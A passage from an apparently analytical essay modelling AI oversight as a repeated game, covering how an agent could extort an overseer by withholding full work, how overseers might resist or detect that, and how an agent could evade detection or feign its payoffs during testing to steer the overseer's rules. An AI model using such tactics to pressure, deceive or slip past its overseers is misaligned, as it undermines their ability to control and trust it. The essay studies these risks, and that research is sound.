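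With an extortion factor of 3, the overseer loses 0.91 per period by refusing (it earns 1 instead of 1.91), and the agent loses 2.73 (it earns 1 instead of 3.73). If the agent gives way and accepts an equal split, both earn 3 per period, which is 1.09 more than the overseer would earn by complying. The overseer then needs about eight periods of equal splits to recover what it lost in ten periods of refusal.

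Suppose 1,000 periods remain, and the overseer is willing to refuse for 100 of them before it gives up. Refusing is worthwhile for the overseer if the chance that the agent concedes within those 100 periods is above 9%. If the agent concedes, it earns 3 per period from now on. If it holds out, it earns 1 per period until the overseer gives up and 3.73 per period afterward. The agent therefore does better by holding out if the refusal will last for less than 4/15 of the remaining time, which is 267 periods here. An agent that knew of the overseer's 100-period limit would hold out.

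Refusal achieves nothing against an agent that can't change. Press and Dyson call resistance in this case "futile", since the overseer gives up 0.91 per period for no return. The agent's commitment is credible if its strategy is fixed in a program that nobody will revise and the overseer knows this. It is less credible if a developer keeps adjusting the agent to raise its payoff, because the developer would have a reason to respond to a long refusal. The overseer can't learn by refusing which kind of agent it faces, since a committed agent and a patient one both keep withholding full work.

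An unconditional refusal also gives an adaptable agent no reason to improve its terms. If the overseer withholds latitude whatever the agent does, no strategy earns the agent more than 1. The overseer has to make its cooperation depend on the agent's conduct, so that a fairer agent earns more.

### Making greed unprofitable

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, describe fixed strategies that resist extortion. They call a strategy "unbending" if an extortionate agent's score against it falls steadily as the agent raises its extortion factor. The agent's score must also not depend on how sharply it reacts to each outcome, so it cannot recover its losses by adjusting its reactions.

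All zero-determinant strategies that measure the two players' gains from a baseline above mutual defection have this property, including the generous ones. So does the PSO Gambler, a memory-one strategy that a computer search method called particle swarm optimization produced. An overseer using it would behave as follows:

| Last period | Chance that the overseer grants latitude next |
|---|---|
| Latitude granted, full work | 100% |
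| Latitude granted, partial work | 52% |
| Latitude withheld, full work | 0% |
| Latitude withheld, partial work | 12% |

To take more than an equal share, the agent must sometimes break off mutual cooperation, and a greedier agent does so more often. This often leads to mutual refusal, which an extortionate agent never ends. The overseer waits about eight periods on average before it tries cooperating again, and the agent earns only 1 per period until then.

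The next table gives the average scores of agents with different extortion factors, with the agent's score first.

| Extortion factor | Overseer always grants latitude | Overseer is generous, with a factor of 2 | Overseer uses the PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31, 2.54 | 2.50, 2.00 | 2.14, 1.76 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 | 1.99, 1.50 |
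| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 | 1.91, 1.30 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 | 1.84, 1.08 |

The extortionate agent still outscores the overseer in every match, but it would earn more by asking for an equal split. If it insists on a factor of 3, the overseer loses 0.51 or 0.61 per period compared with full compliance, less than the 0.91 it would lose by always refusing.

Full work is the best reply to either strategy, even for an agent that is not restricted to extortion. The generous overseer keeps its shortfall from 3 at twice the agent's, so the agent could score above 3 only if the overseer did too, and the payoffs don't allow that. Against the PSO Gambler, an agent in steady mutual cooperation would gain 2 points immediately from a period of partial work, then lose about 16 on average before cooperation resumed, even if it responded as well as possible.

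Some other unbending strategies are less reliable. Chen and Fu simulated an agent that adapts its responses to the overseer's last move, in a game where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 4. Against some strategies of the PSO Gambler's type, the agent could end up cooperating or always defecting, depending on where it started. Against others, and against zero-determinant strategies with the higher baseline, it always learned to cooperate. When both sides adapted, the overseer could still produce fairness while learning quickly, as long as it stayed partly unbending.

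An overseer with a fixed unbending strategy does badly against an agent that never works fully. Against such an agent, the generous overseer averages 0.78 and the PSO Gambler 0.80, but each could get 1 by refusing. Chen and Fu add that players may struggle to recognize extortion and may give up resisting too soon.

In a large computer tournament, resisting extortion earned more points than extorting. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, matched 204 strategies against one another. The memory-one PSO Gambler outscored its opponent in only 21% of matches but came fourth in average score, with 2.91 per round. One version of EXTORT-2 again won most of its matches (85%) but came 200th, with 1.82. The PSO Gambler's designers had trained it to score well in games of this kind, so the tournament favored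 it.

Unbending strategies can also spread if overseers copy one another. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) simulated players on a grid who tended to adopt their more successful neighbors' strategies. When the only other players always cooperated, extortionists with a large enough extortion factor made up half the population in the long run. When the PSO Gambler was also present, extortionists never became dominant, however large their factor.

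### Learning to value fairness

An overseer that learns could change what it tries to improve instead of fixing its strategy. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, propose a rule called fairness-mediated team learning. At each step, the learner considers a small random change to its strategy. It sometimes accepts the change only if the two players' total payoff would rise, and at other times only if the gap between their payoffs would shrink. The probability that it aims for the higher total is

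exp(−gap² / 2σ²),

where σ is its tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, the learner always aims for the higher total when the payoffs are equal, does so 61% of the time when they differ by 0.1, and almost never does when they differ by 0.3.

McAvoy and colleagues tested the rule in a game where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. When two selfish learners started from random strategies, only about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation. When one of the two used the new rule, most pairs ended up cooperating. Even if both began by always defecting, the fairness-minded learner started to cooperate occasionally because this raised the players' combined payoff. It then learned to cooperate conditionally, which gave its selfish partner a reason to cooperate too.

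The rule needs both goals, a high total payoff and equal payoffs. A learner that pursued only the total came to cooperate unconditionally, and its partner exploited it. One that pursued only equal payoffs tended to end up with equal but low ones. Combining equal payoffs with self-interest worked about as badly as self-interest alone.

A fixed extortionist is a harder case, because any change that raises the total payoff also widens the gap between the two players. With an extortion factor of 3 and a tolerance of 0.1, the learner is equally likely to pursue either goal when the agent earns 1.18 and the overseer 1.06. We should therefore expect the learner to stay close to mutual refusal, earning about 0.85 less per period than it would by complying. With a tolerance of 1, the two goals are equally likely when the agent earns 2.77 and the overseer 1.59. A more tolerant overseer earns more against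 an extortionist, but the extortionist's gain is three times as large.

Human behavior fits fairness-minded learning better than selfish learning. McAvoy and colleagues reanalyzed a 60-round experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, in which students learned to cooperate with generous programs but mostly not with extortionate ones, even though both kinds rewarded cooperation. In simulations, selfish learners learned to cooperate with both kinds, while fairness-minded learners did not fully cooperate with the extortionist.

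In a population where learners could adopt each other's rules, selfish learning won if players judged a rule after fewer than about 20 learning steps, and the fairness-minded rule won if they judged it after about 60. In the games tested, a learner using the fairness-minded rule never earned more than a selfish partner. To use the rule, a learner must be able to tell whether a change would narrow the gap between its earnings and its partner's, so an overseer would need some idea of what the agent gains.

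### A reputation for refusing

An overseer that deals with many agents can treat a refusal as an investment in its reputation. In 1989, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied a player who faces a series of short-lived opponents, each of whom sees what happened before. They showed that if the opponents think there is even a small chance that the player is committed to one action, a sufficiently patient player can imitate that commitment and earn almost as much as if it really were committed.

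Suppose an agent can accept an equal split or demand an extortion factor of 3, and the overseer can comply or refuse. A demand earns the agent 3.73 if the overseer complies and 1 if it refuses, while an equal split earns it 3. The demand is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the chance of refusal is below 4/15, or about 27%.

Suppose the agents initially think there is a 1% chance that this overseer always refuses. An agent makes a demand only if it thinks the chance of refusal is below 4/15, so by Bayes' rule each refusal multiplies the agents' probability that the overseer always refuses by more than 15/4. That probability is at least 3.75% after one refusal, 14% after two, and 52% after three. Since 52% is above 4/15, no later agent will make the demand. In general, the number of demands is at most ln μ / ln π, where μ is the initial probability that the overseer always refuses and π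 is the chance of refusal that deters a demand.

An overseer that meets 100 agents in turn, each for the same length of time, would earn 1 from at most three of them and 3 from the rest. It would average at least 2.94, compared with 1.91 if it complied every time. Patience matters because the number of refusals needed doesn't grow with the number of agents.

The bound depends on the agents being short-lived. A single agent that stays for the whole relationship might accept early losses to build its own reputation for never conceding. Reputation can also help the agent if it stays while overseers are replaced.

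The trust game studied by D'Arcangelo and colleagues had this structure, and some trusted players with a visible record earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. If partners can see only the last move, no equilibrium gives the trusted player that much. A partner's best reply to someone who cooperates half the time is to trust them whatever their last move was, but then the trusted player would do better by never cooperating. A visible record removes this obstacle because the trusted player can build a reputation for cooperating just often enough to be trusted. Publishing an agent's record therefore doesn't protect an overseer unless the overseer also insists on a high standard.

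### Leaving, replacing the agent or changing the payoffs

Refusing within the game hurts the overseer, but leaving the game might not. Suppose the overseer could get the work done another way and earn w per period. It would leave any agent that offered it less than w, so an agent that keeps the overseer could earn at most 5 − 2w/3.

| Overseer's payoff from leaving | Highest extortion factor it would accept | Agent's best score |
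|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.00 |

This defense works even if the agent can't change its strategy, because the overseer gains as soon as it leaves. But an agent that knows w before committing to a strategy would choose a factor low enough to keep the overseer, so the overseer's protection is only as good as its alternative.

That alternative could be another agent. If the overseer loses 20 points with each replacement and half the candidates accept an equal split, it will lose 40 points on average to find one that does. The gain of 1.09 points per period makes up for this loss in 37 periods, plus the time it takes to learn what each new agent is like. If every candidate is a copy of the same model with the same strategy, replacing the agent won't help.

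A player who can replace a partner can also use that power for extortion, as some did in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues. The extortionists who held this power cooperated in 37% of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59%. In groups without an extortionist, both sides cooperated in 52%. An overseer with the same power could insist on an equal split or extort the agent.

Changing the payoffs can weaken the agent's strategy. Chen and Fu examine games in which the two sides' total payoff is lower when only one cooperates than when both defect. In one of these games, each side gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets −3 and the other gets 2. The overseer uses win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

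With an extortion factor of 2, the agent then averages −0.45 and the overseer −0.23. The agent's result is still twice the overseer's, but both are now losses. With a factor of 5, the agent loses 0.58 and the overseer only 0.12.

An agent that cared about its payoff would stop demanding more, but teaching it to stop lowers the overseer's own payoff. The overseer could have earned 0 by always refusing, or 0.56 by complying with the agent whose factor is 2. These payoffs also increase the loss from every failure to coordinate, including honest mistakes.

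### Choosing a learning rule in advance

The designer of an automated overseer may have to choose its learning rule without knowing what the agent wants. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* compares learning rules, assuming that the agent knows the rule and plans the best possible response to it. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the agent's payoffs are, and clearly better for some payoffs.

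In some games, another rule dominates multiplicative weights. A no-swap-regret rule is never dominated, and it also limits what the agent can gain by steering the overseer. Many other rules are also undominated, so a no-swap-regret rule is not necessarily the best choice against every agent.

The paper represents each rule as a "menu", the set of long-run outcomes an agent can bring about by playing against it. All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu, and the menu of every no-regret rule contains it. A designer can start from the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that would benefit the overseer. The agent uses its first few moves to signal which outcome it wants, and both sides then follow a schedule that produces it. If the agent departs from the schedule, the overseer returns to the original rule for the rest of the game.

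In the oversight case, the original rule amounts to withholding latitude, which limits the agent's payoff to 1. The designer could add mutual cooperation as an option, and an agent that wanted a high payoff would choose it and earn 3. But the overseer would then have to give up its no-regret guarantee, which in this game requires it to almost always withhold latitude.

A designer who knew the agent's payoffs could go further and extort the agent. The overseer could offer latitude in only a third of periods, and only if the agent always worked fully. The agent would earn 1, no less than it would without a deal, and the overseer would earn 4.33.

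This offer is risky if the designer is unsure what the agent wants. Suppose some agents get 2 rather than 1 from partial work without latitude. They would accept only if the overseer granted latitude in at least two thirds of periods, which would give the overseer 3.67. If the overseer can make only one offer, it does better with these more generous terms when the chance of meeting such an agent is above 20%.

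Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, solve the general version of this problem, in which the designer has a list of possible agents and their probabilities. They give an efficient method for finding the best no-regret rule. Without the no-regret requirement, their method for finding a nearly optimal rule is efficient only when the game or the list is small.

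### Detecting extortion from play

The overseer loses less from several of these defenses if it uses them only against extortionists. Knight and colleagues propose a way to recognize an extortionist from its moves. They measure how often the agent cooperates after each of the four outcomes of a round, find the closest strategy that fits the extortion formula, and add up the squared differences between the measured rates and that strategy's. A small total and a fitted extortion factor above one suggest extortion.

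In one 20-round example, a version of EXTORT-2 that should cooperate with probabilities of 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 cooperated at rates of 1, 1/5, 3/8 and 0. These rates don't satisfy the exact formula, but the closest fit has an extortion factor of 1.94 and a total squared difference of only 0.04. Constant defection gives a similar total, 0.06, but its fitted factor is −2.9, so the overseer has to check both the total and the factor.

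With much more data, the method is very accurate. Over repeated matches of 2,000 rounds, it estimated factors of 1.998, 3.002 and 10.007 for strategies whose true factors were 2, 3 and 10. Knight and colleagues don't set a cutoff or report how often the method would flag an honest agent as an extortionist or miss a real one.

A simpler test, which counts how often the agent fails to work fully after a period of mutual cooperation, gives an idea of the error rates. The χ = 3 agent does so 2 times in 13, or 15% of the time. Suppose an honest agent does so by mistake 5% of the time. If the overseer observes 100 such occasions and raises an alarm at ten or more lapses, it will wrongly accuse 2.8% of honest agents and miss 4.5% of extortionists. With 50 occasions and a threshold of six, it will wrongly accuse 3.8% and miss 20%.

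These rates may still be too high if extortion is rare. If one agent in 100 is an extortionist, about three quarters of the alarms from the more accurate test will be false. An overseer that replaced every agent it suspected would mostly replace honest ones.

### When the agent knows the defense

An agent that knew of this test could easily evade it. By reacting a tenth as sharply, it could enforce the same three-to-one split but lapse after only 1.5% of periods of mutual cooperation, less often than the honest agent. Its lapses would last about 37 periods on average if the overseer kept granting latitude, so the overseer would also have to track their length.

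Fairness-minded learning is vulnerable if the agent can hide its gains. Suppose the overseer always grants latitude and sees none of the agent's gain from partial work. The agent with a factor of 3 would then appear to earn 1.91, the same as the overseer, and the overseer would see no inequality to correct. McAvoy and colleagues tested their rule against selfish learners, so their results don't show how it would perform against an agent that planned around it.

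Unbending strategies work better when the agent knows about them, because it can see that full work earns it the most reward instead of losing reward while it learns this by trial and error. A reputation for refusing has no effect unless agents know of it, and the theory of menus assumes that the agent knows the overseer's rule. The threat to leave also works when the agent knows about it, although an agent that knows exactly what leaving is worth to the overseer can demand everything above that amount.

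Knowing the overseer's strategy makes no difference to an agent that has already committed to its own. If the overseer's strategy is also fixed and does not yield, both earn well below 3 as long as neither changes.

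## What happens when both sides model each other?

An overseer might be an AI system as capable as the agent it supervises, or two agents with different owners might each try to claim more than half of what they produce together. In either case, each side can commit to a strategy, predict how the other will respond and try to influence that response. If both strategies are fixed and neither yields, the worst case is that both sides are extortioners.

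### Two extortioners

Suppose the agent uses an extortion factor of χ and the overseer uses a factor of ψ. Each enforces its own line:

agent's score − 1 = χ × (overseer's score − 1)

overseer's score − 1 = ψ × (agent's score − 1)

Substituting the second equation into the first shows that the agent's gain equals χψ times itself. Since χψ is greater than one, the agent's gain must be zero. The overseer's gain must then also be zero, so both sides score exactly 1.

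The two sides together earn 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does. A lemma in *Partners or rivals?* by Hilbe and colleagues implies that their total can average 2 only if both defect in almost every period.

If both sides use the χ = 3 strategy, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), and start by cooperating, they fall into mutual defection after about seven periods on average. They stay there because neither cooperates after a period in which both defected.

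Either side would do better to give in. The next table treats the choice of a whole strategy as a single move and lists the agent's score first. Extorting means using an extortion factor of 3, and complying means cooperating in every round.

| | Overseer extorts | Overseer complies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent extorts | 1, 1 | 3.73, 1.91 |
| Agent complies | 1.91, 3.73 | 3, 3 |

The choice between extorting and complying has the structure of Chicken. A side that visibly commits first can expect a payoff-maximizing opponent to comply. If both commit without seeing each other's choice, one equilibrium is for each to extort with probability 4/9. They then deadlock about 20% of the time and average 2.52 each, less than the 3 they would each earn if both complied.

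### Why extortion does not take over

If developers copy agents that do well, a successful extortioner will soon meet others like itself. Evolutionary game theory studies this effect in populations whose members copy strategies that earn more. The table shows how the χ = 3 extortioner does against several opponents, and what each opponent earns against a copy of itself.

| Opponent | Extortioner's average | Opponent's average | Opponent's average against its copy |
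|---|---|---|---|
| Another χ = 3 extortioner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 |
| Generous, with a factor of 2 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 3 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 |

A rare newcomer in a large population almost always meets the established type. An extortioner can therefore spread among unconditional cooperators, because it earns 3.73 from them while they earn 3 from each other, but it can't spread among generous or win-stay, lose-shift players. All three cooperative types can spread among extortioners, because they earn more than the 1 that extortioners earn from each other.

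Adami and Hintze (2012) tested this in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* with an equalizer, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which fixes the other player's score at 2. It wins every match against win-stay, lose-shift, with an average score of 2.45. But it earns only 2 against its own copy, so win-stay, lose-shift players earn more overall in any mixed population. In simulations with 1,024 players, the equalizer lost out whether it started with 40% or 60% of the population. Adami and Hintze give a shorter argument against extortionate strategies, which is that two extortioners earn 1 each, while other strategies earn more than that against them.

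When Adami and Hintze also let strategies mutate, populations that began with the equalizer evolved over runs of about 500 generations into a forgiving strategy they call the general cooperator. Most mutants of a zero-determinant strategy no longer enforce any linear relation between the players' scores, and the original does badly against many of them. If both strategies stayed fixed, the equalizer should win, because it earns 2.125 against the general cooperator, slightly more than the 2.11 that two general cooperators earn from each other.

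### From extortion to generosity

Extortion can still help a population of defectors begin to cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues simulated this in a game where a player who cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other player gains 3. When the only strategies were unconditional defection and win-stay, lose-shift, the population mostly defected. Cooperation has trouble getting started because a win-stay, lose-shift player loses 0.5 points per round on average against a defector, who gains 1.5.

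Adding an extortioner with a factor of 2 changed the outcome in sufficiently large populations. Extortioners and defectors both earn zero when they meet, so extortioners can become common by chance. Cooperation can then spread because a win-stay, lose-shift player earns 0.42 against an extortioner, while extortioners earn nothing from each other. Tit for tat filled the same role slightly better. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, similarly compare extortion to a Trojan horse in populations where players interact with their neighbors.

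Generous strategies do well once cooperation is established, provided they are not too generous. Stewart and Plotkin derive the limit for a population of N players in which payoffs have only a weak effect on who copies whom. No other strategy has a selective advantage against a generous one if its factor is at most

(2N − 1)/(N + 1).

The limit is 1.25 for three players and 1.97 for a hundred, and it approaches 2 as the population grows. In a large population, a generous player can therefore fall short of the mutual cooperation payoff by up to about twice as much as the other side does. If it falls short by more than that, defectors gain too much from it.

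Stewart and Plotkin also ran simulations in which new strategies could have any four probabilities of cooperating. Except in very small populations, the players spent more than 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as they would by chance.

Generosity may not last. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes a cycle in which extortioners help a large population move from selfish strategies to generous ones, which never outscore the other player. Other strategies can then undermine the generous ones.

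### Where extortion lasts

Extortion can persist in a very small population, and a single agent and its overseer are a population of two. Suppose everyone in a group of M players is an extortioner except one newcomer, who gains y above mutual defection in each match. Each extortioner gains χy from its one match with the newcomer and nothing from the rest, for an average of χy/(M − 1) per match. The newcomer does better only if M is greater than 1 + χ. If the extortion factor χ is 3, that takes at least five players. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, which allowed every memory-one strategy, selection favored extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer.

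Extortioners can also last if they belong to a separate population and never have to play each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each with 20 symbionts, all of which began by cooperating unconditionally. When hosts and symbionts evolved at similar rates, both ended up always defecting. When the symbionts evolved 200 times as fast, they first gained by exploiting their hosts, but the hosts then evolved extortion. Relative to mutual defection, the hosts gained more than ten times as much as the symbionts, and the hosts earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

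Extortioners in a single population would need a way to recognize each other. Adami and Hintze considered equalizers that cooperate with players who carry the same tag and use their usual strategy against everyone else. These players can displace unconditional defectors if they make up more than 20% of the population at the start. They need more than 69% to displace defectors who also cooperate with their own kind.

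The thresholds are lower for χ = 3 extortioners that recognize each other. They earn 3 from each other and 1 from unconditional defectors, who earn 1 from everyone, so even a very small group of extortioners can spread. Against defectors that cooperate among themselves, the larger group wins.

Tags can be faked, but players can also identify each other by how they play. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) studied 164 strategies in evolving populations. Those that best resisted invasion used a handshake, a pattern of moves that identifies a player's own kind. Copies of one AI model might recognize each other similarly, which would remove the main weakness of extortion in a population.

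### Extortioners that adapt to each other

Two extortioners deadlock because neither changes its strategy. The outcome can be different if both adapt, as Google researchers found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026). They trained small neural networks that remember the whole game and can adapt to their opponent as they play. Each game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone.

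In the main experiment, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against random memory-one strategies, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. Some agents learned through predictive policy improvement (PPI), in which the agent learns to predict the course of the game, simulates 15 rounds ahead and favors moves that lead to higher payoffs. Others learned through A2C, a standard method that reinforces moves that turn out well. With either method, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

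To find out why, the researchers separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent only against random memory-one strategies. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and move to a best response.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, and the new one learned to exploit this by drawing it into unequal cooperation.
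3. They took two of these extortioners and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperation within a game, and the changes to their weights reinforced the shift.

In the second stage, the PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 per round and the A2C extortioner about 1.25. Only the A2C agent did better than mutual cooperation, which would have earned 1. Its score is within the range of true extortion, which can earn up to 1.5 with these payoffs. However, its play was irregular, and the researchers suspect it had found a more complex way to exploit this particular opponent. The frozen PPI agent may also have been harder to exploit.

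The third stage was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved toward cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point.

Two further experiments show how much the mixture of opponents mattered. Agents that trained only against other learning agents ended up defecting. So did agents that knew at the start of each game whether they faced a learning agent or a memory-one strategy, and which strategy it was. This information left both sides worse off because an agent that has it doesn't need to learn about its opponent during the game, so the other side has no adaptation to exploit.

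The researchers suggest that language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, because they also adapt within a conversation and train on varied material. The experiments did not test this, since the networks they used were far smaller and played only this game.

### Cooperation or deadlock?

During a deadlock, an isolated cooperative move gains a player more on average than it loses. The learning overseer could discover this, and so could an adaptive extortioner, but a fixed extortioner never makes that move. If both players discover this, both become more cooperative.

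Agents that learn to steer other learners show a similar pattern. According to the Google researchers' summary of work by Meulemans and colleagues, these agents first learn to extort naive learners, which moves them away from constant defection. When two such agents meet, their attempts to steer each other make both more cooperative. They need to train with both kinds of partner, because they have little incentive to move away from defection without naive learners to extort, and no reason to stop extorting unless they also face each other.

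Mutual steering can also end with one side exploiting the other. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, LOLA and the genetic version of M-FOS each tried to steer the other, but M-FOS was much better at it and left LOLA worse off than mutual defection would have.

These results suggest that mutual pressure leads to cooperation when both sides keep adapting and have similar power to influence each other. If only one side adapts, it tends to comply, and if neither does, they deadlock. Even two well-matched adaptive agents may not stay cooperative, because each becomes more tempting to exploit as it grows more willing to cooperate.

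### Coercion between pricing algorithms

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, model unequal influence in a market where two firms sell competing products. One firm sets its price with an algorithm that can respond to the rival's price within a period, and the firm seldom revises the algorithm's rule. The rival changes its price once per period and considers only that period's profit.

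The table gives their example for a simple market with no production costs. Each pair lists the algorithmic firm's price or profit first.

| Algorithmic firm's advantage | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Commitment to a rule | 1.14, 1.05 | 0.76, 0.82 |
| Instant response | 1.05, 1.14 | 0.82, 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93, 2.15 | 1.21, 0.76 |

With both advantages, the algorithmic firm charges 1.93 as long as its rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the algorithm immediately switches to the most profitable response, which undercuts the rival when the rival's price is high. The rival's best alternative would be to charge 1.14, which would earn it no more than complying does. Almost all of the gain over ordinary competition therefore goes to the algorithmic firm. If the two firms had colluded to maximize joint profit, each would have charged 2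 and earned 1, which is less than the algorithmic firm earns through coercion.

The combination of speed and commitment matters because a fast response changes what the rival gains from each price, while commitment stops the firm from abandoning its rule for a quick profit. The hosts in the biological simulation benefited from a similar commitment, since their strategies changed much more slowly than the symbionts' did.

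The rival does not have to understand the algorithm. Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that sees only its own prices and profits and keeps adjusting its price in whichever direction raises its profit. If both firms learned this way and set prices at the same time, they would end up at the competitive price of 1. An algorithmic firm that can fully commit and respond instantly can instead keep its price at a fixed fraction of the rival's. In the example market, the best fraction is about 92%. The rival then learns to charge 1.73 and earns 0.87, while the algorithmic firm charges 1.60 and earns 1.07. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, prices quickly approached the coercive outcome when the rival used a learning rule.

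Here a committed algorithm coerces a learner, though in a theoretical model rather than in market data. The algorithm depends on the rival pursuing its own profit, whereas a zero-determinant strategy holds profits in a fixed ratio whatever the rival does.

If the algorithm instead used a less aggressive rule and immediately matched the rival's price, both firms in a symmetric market would end up charging the collusive price and earning equal profits. Like tit for tat, price matching gives up the larger share of profits that the algorithmic firm would earn from the harsher rule if it had strong commitment.

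*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that prices can stay above the competitive level even when both sellers' algorithms maximize their own revenue and neither contains an explicit threat. High prices alone therefore don't show that one algorithm is coercing another.

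## How well do these models fit the oversight of AI systems?

The oversight case used so far has one agent, one overseer and fixed payoffs, and the overseer can only grant or withhold latitude. Real AI systems have several overseers with different powers. A developer trains the model and can change it, while an operator decides what it may do in a product. Users rate its answers or stop using it, and automated monitors, many of them AI models, check its actions. The table compares the usual arrangements with the conditions for extortion.

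| Condition | Training | Deployment with user feedback | Automated monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's strategy stays fixed | No, each update changes it | Yes, between updates | Yes, between updates |
| Agent has a stable stake | Reward, which the developer sets | Only if feedback affects later training | Unclear |
| Agent sees the overseer's last move | No | Often | Sometimes |
| Overseer adapts to its own results | Yes | Yes | The monitor does not, but its operators may |
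| Overseer cannot change or stop the agent | No | Users cannot change it, but can leave | No |
| Overseers do not share information | No | Largely true of users | No |

### Training

Models of extortion fit training less well than they fit other forms of oversight. To extort a developer, an agent would have to keep answering low reward with poor work until the developer gave way. But each low reward makes that behavior less likely in future, so the agent's strategy weakens rather than forcing the developer to give way.

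The developer also sets the payoffs. In the oversight case, partial work under latitude earns the agent 5 regardless of what the overseer prefers. The developer can make full work the agent's best move by giving partial work a reward of 0, but how well this works depends on how reliably the developer can tell partial work from full work.

An agent usually begins a training episode with no record of earlier ones, so it cannot make its work depend on how the developer responded last time. Training could still produce an agent that later extorts someone else, as it did in the laboratory games where reward accumulated over several episodes.

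### Deployment and monitoring

A deployed model fits the theory more closely. Its weights may stay fixed for months while its users learn from daily experience. If it can see its current permissions before it starts work, it could extort a user without remembering earlier periods. All copies of the model follow the same rule, so a user who works with a new copy every day still faces the same strategy.

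The agent's stake is harder to identify. A deployed model receives nothing when a user gives it wider permissions, unless the user's reaction affects its later training. The company that sells the model does have a stake, and could design a service that works better for customers who grant the model more access, in which case the company would be extorting customers through the model.

An automated monitor with fixed weights applies the same test whatever happens, so it cannot learn to give in to extortion, but the people who configure it can. They may loosen strict settings that slow the work down, and an agent that worked well only under loose settings would encourage this. The agent would have to know which settings were in force.

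An agent that can hide its partial work has little need for extortion, because it can take what it wants. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that some frontier models in simulations acted covertly against their operators' instructions. Acting covertly is a way to evade oversight rather than win concessions from it.

### When the overseer learns first and sets the rules afterward

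Developers commonly test a system, work out how it tends to behave, and then decide what to allow. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game with unknown payoffs. The overseer tries different rules, observes how the agent responds to each, and commits to the one that seems best for itself. Here the overseer is the one that commits, but the agent can influence which rule the overseer chooses by acting as if its payoffs were different.

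*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. Its payoffs also fit an overseer that can review one of two tasks in each period, while the agent diverts effort from one of them. If the overseer reviews the task the agent diverted effort from, both get 0. If it reviews the other task, the overseer loses 1, and the agent gains 3 for diverting effort from task A or 1 for task B.

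Suppose the agent responds truthfully. The overseer learns that A is worth three times as much to the agent as B, so it reviews A 75% of the time and B 25%. Diverting effort on either task then gains the agent 0.75 on average. The overseer would rather the agent chose A, where it is more likely to be caught, and can ensure this by reviewing A very slightly less often.

Now suppose the agent behaves during the tests as if both tasks were worth 1. The overseer learns to split its reviews evenly.

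| Agent's behavior during the tests | Reviews of A and B | Agent's average gain | Overseer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 75%, 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| As if both tasks were worth 1 | 50%, 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The agent diverts effort on A, which doubles both its own gain and the overseer's loss. An agent that really valued the tasks equally might also choose A, so the overseer cannot tell the two kinds of agent apart, however long it watches.

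An even split is the overseer's maximin strategy, the one that guarantees it the highest payoff whatever the agent does. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, the follower can always do best by misleading the leader into playing its maximin strategy. The leader could have found this strategy without learning anything about the follower, so it gained nothing from testing the follower.

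*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to games in general. A follower that chooses its responses freely can bring about any outcome that leaves the leader with at least its maximin payoff. If the leader commits to a rule that doesn't lead to that outcome, the follower responds in the way that hurts the leader most. The paper also shows that a follower can efficiently compute which false payoffs to imitate. In one version of the paper's simplest example, the follower raises its payoff from 0.1 to 1 while the leader's falls from 0.9 to 0.

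The overseer has a similar guarantee against an extortionist, but it is less likely to notice a problem here because it believes it has chosen the best available rule.

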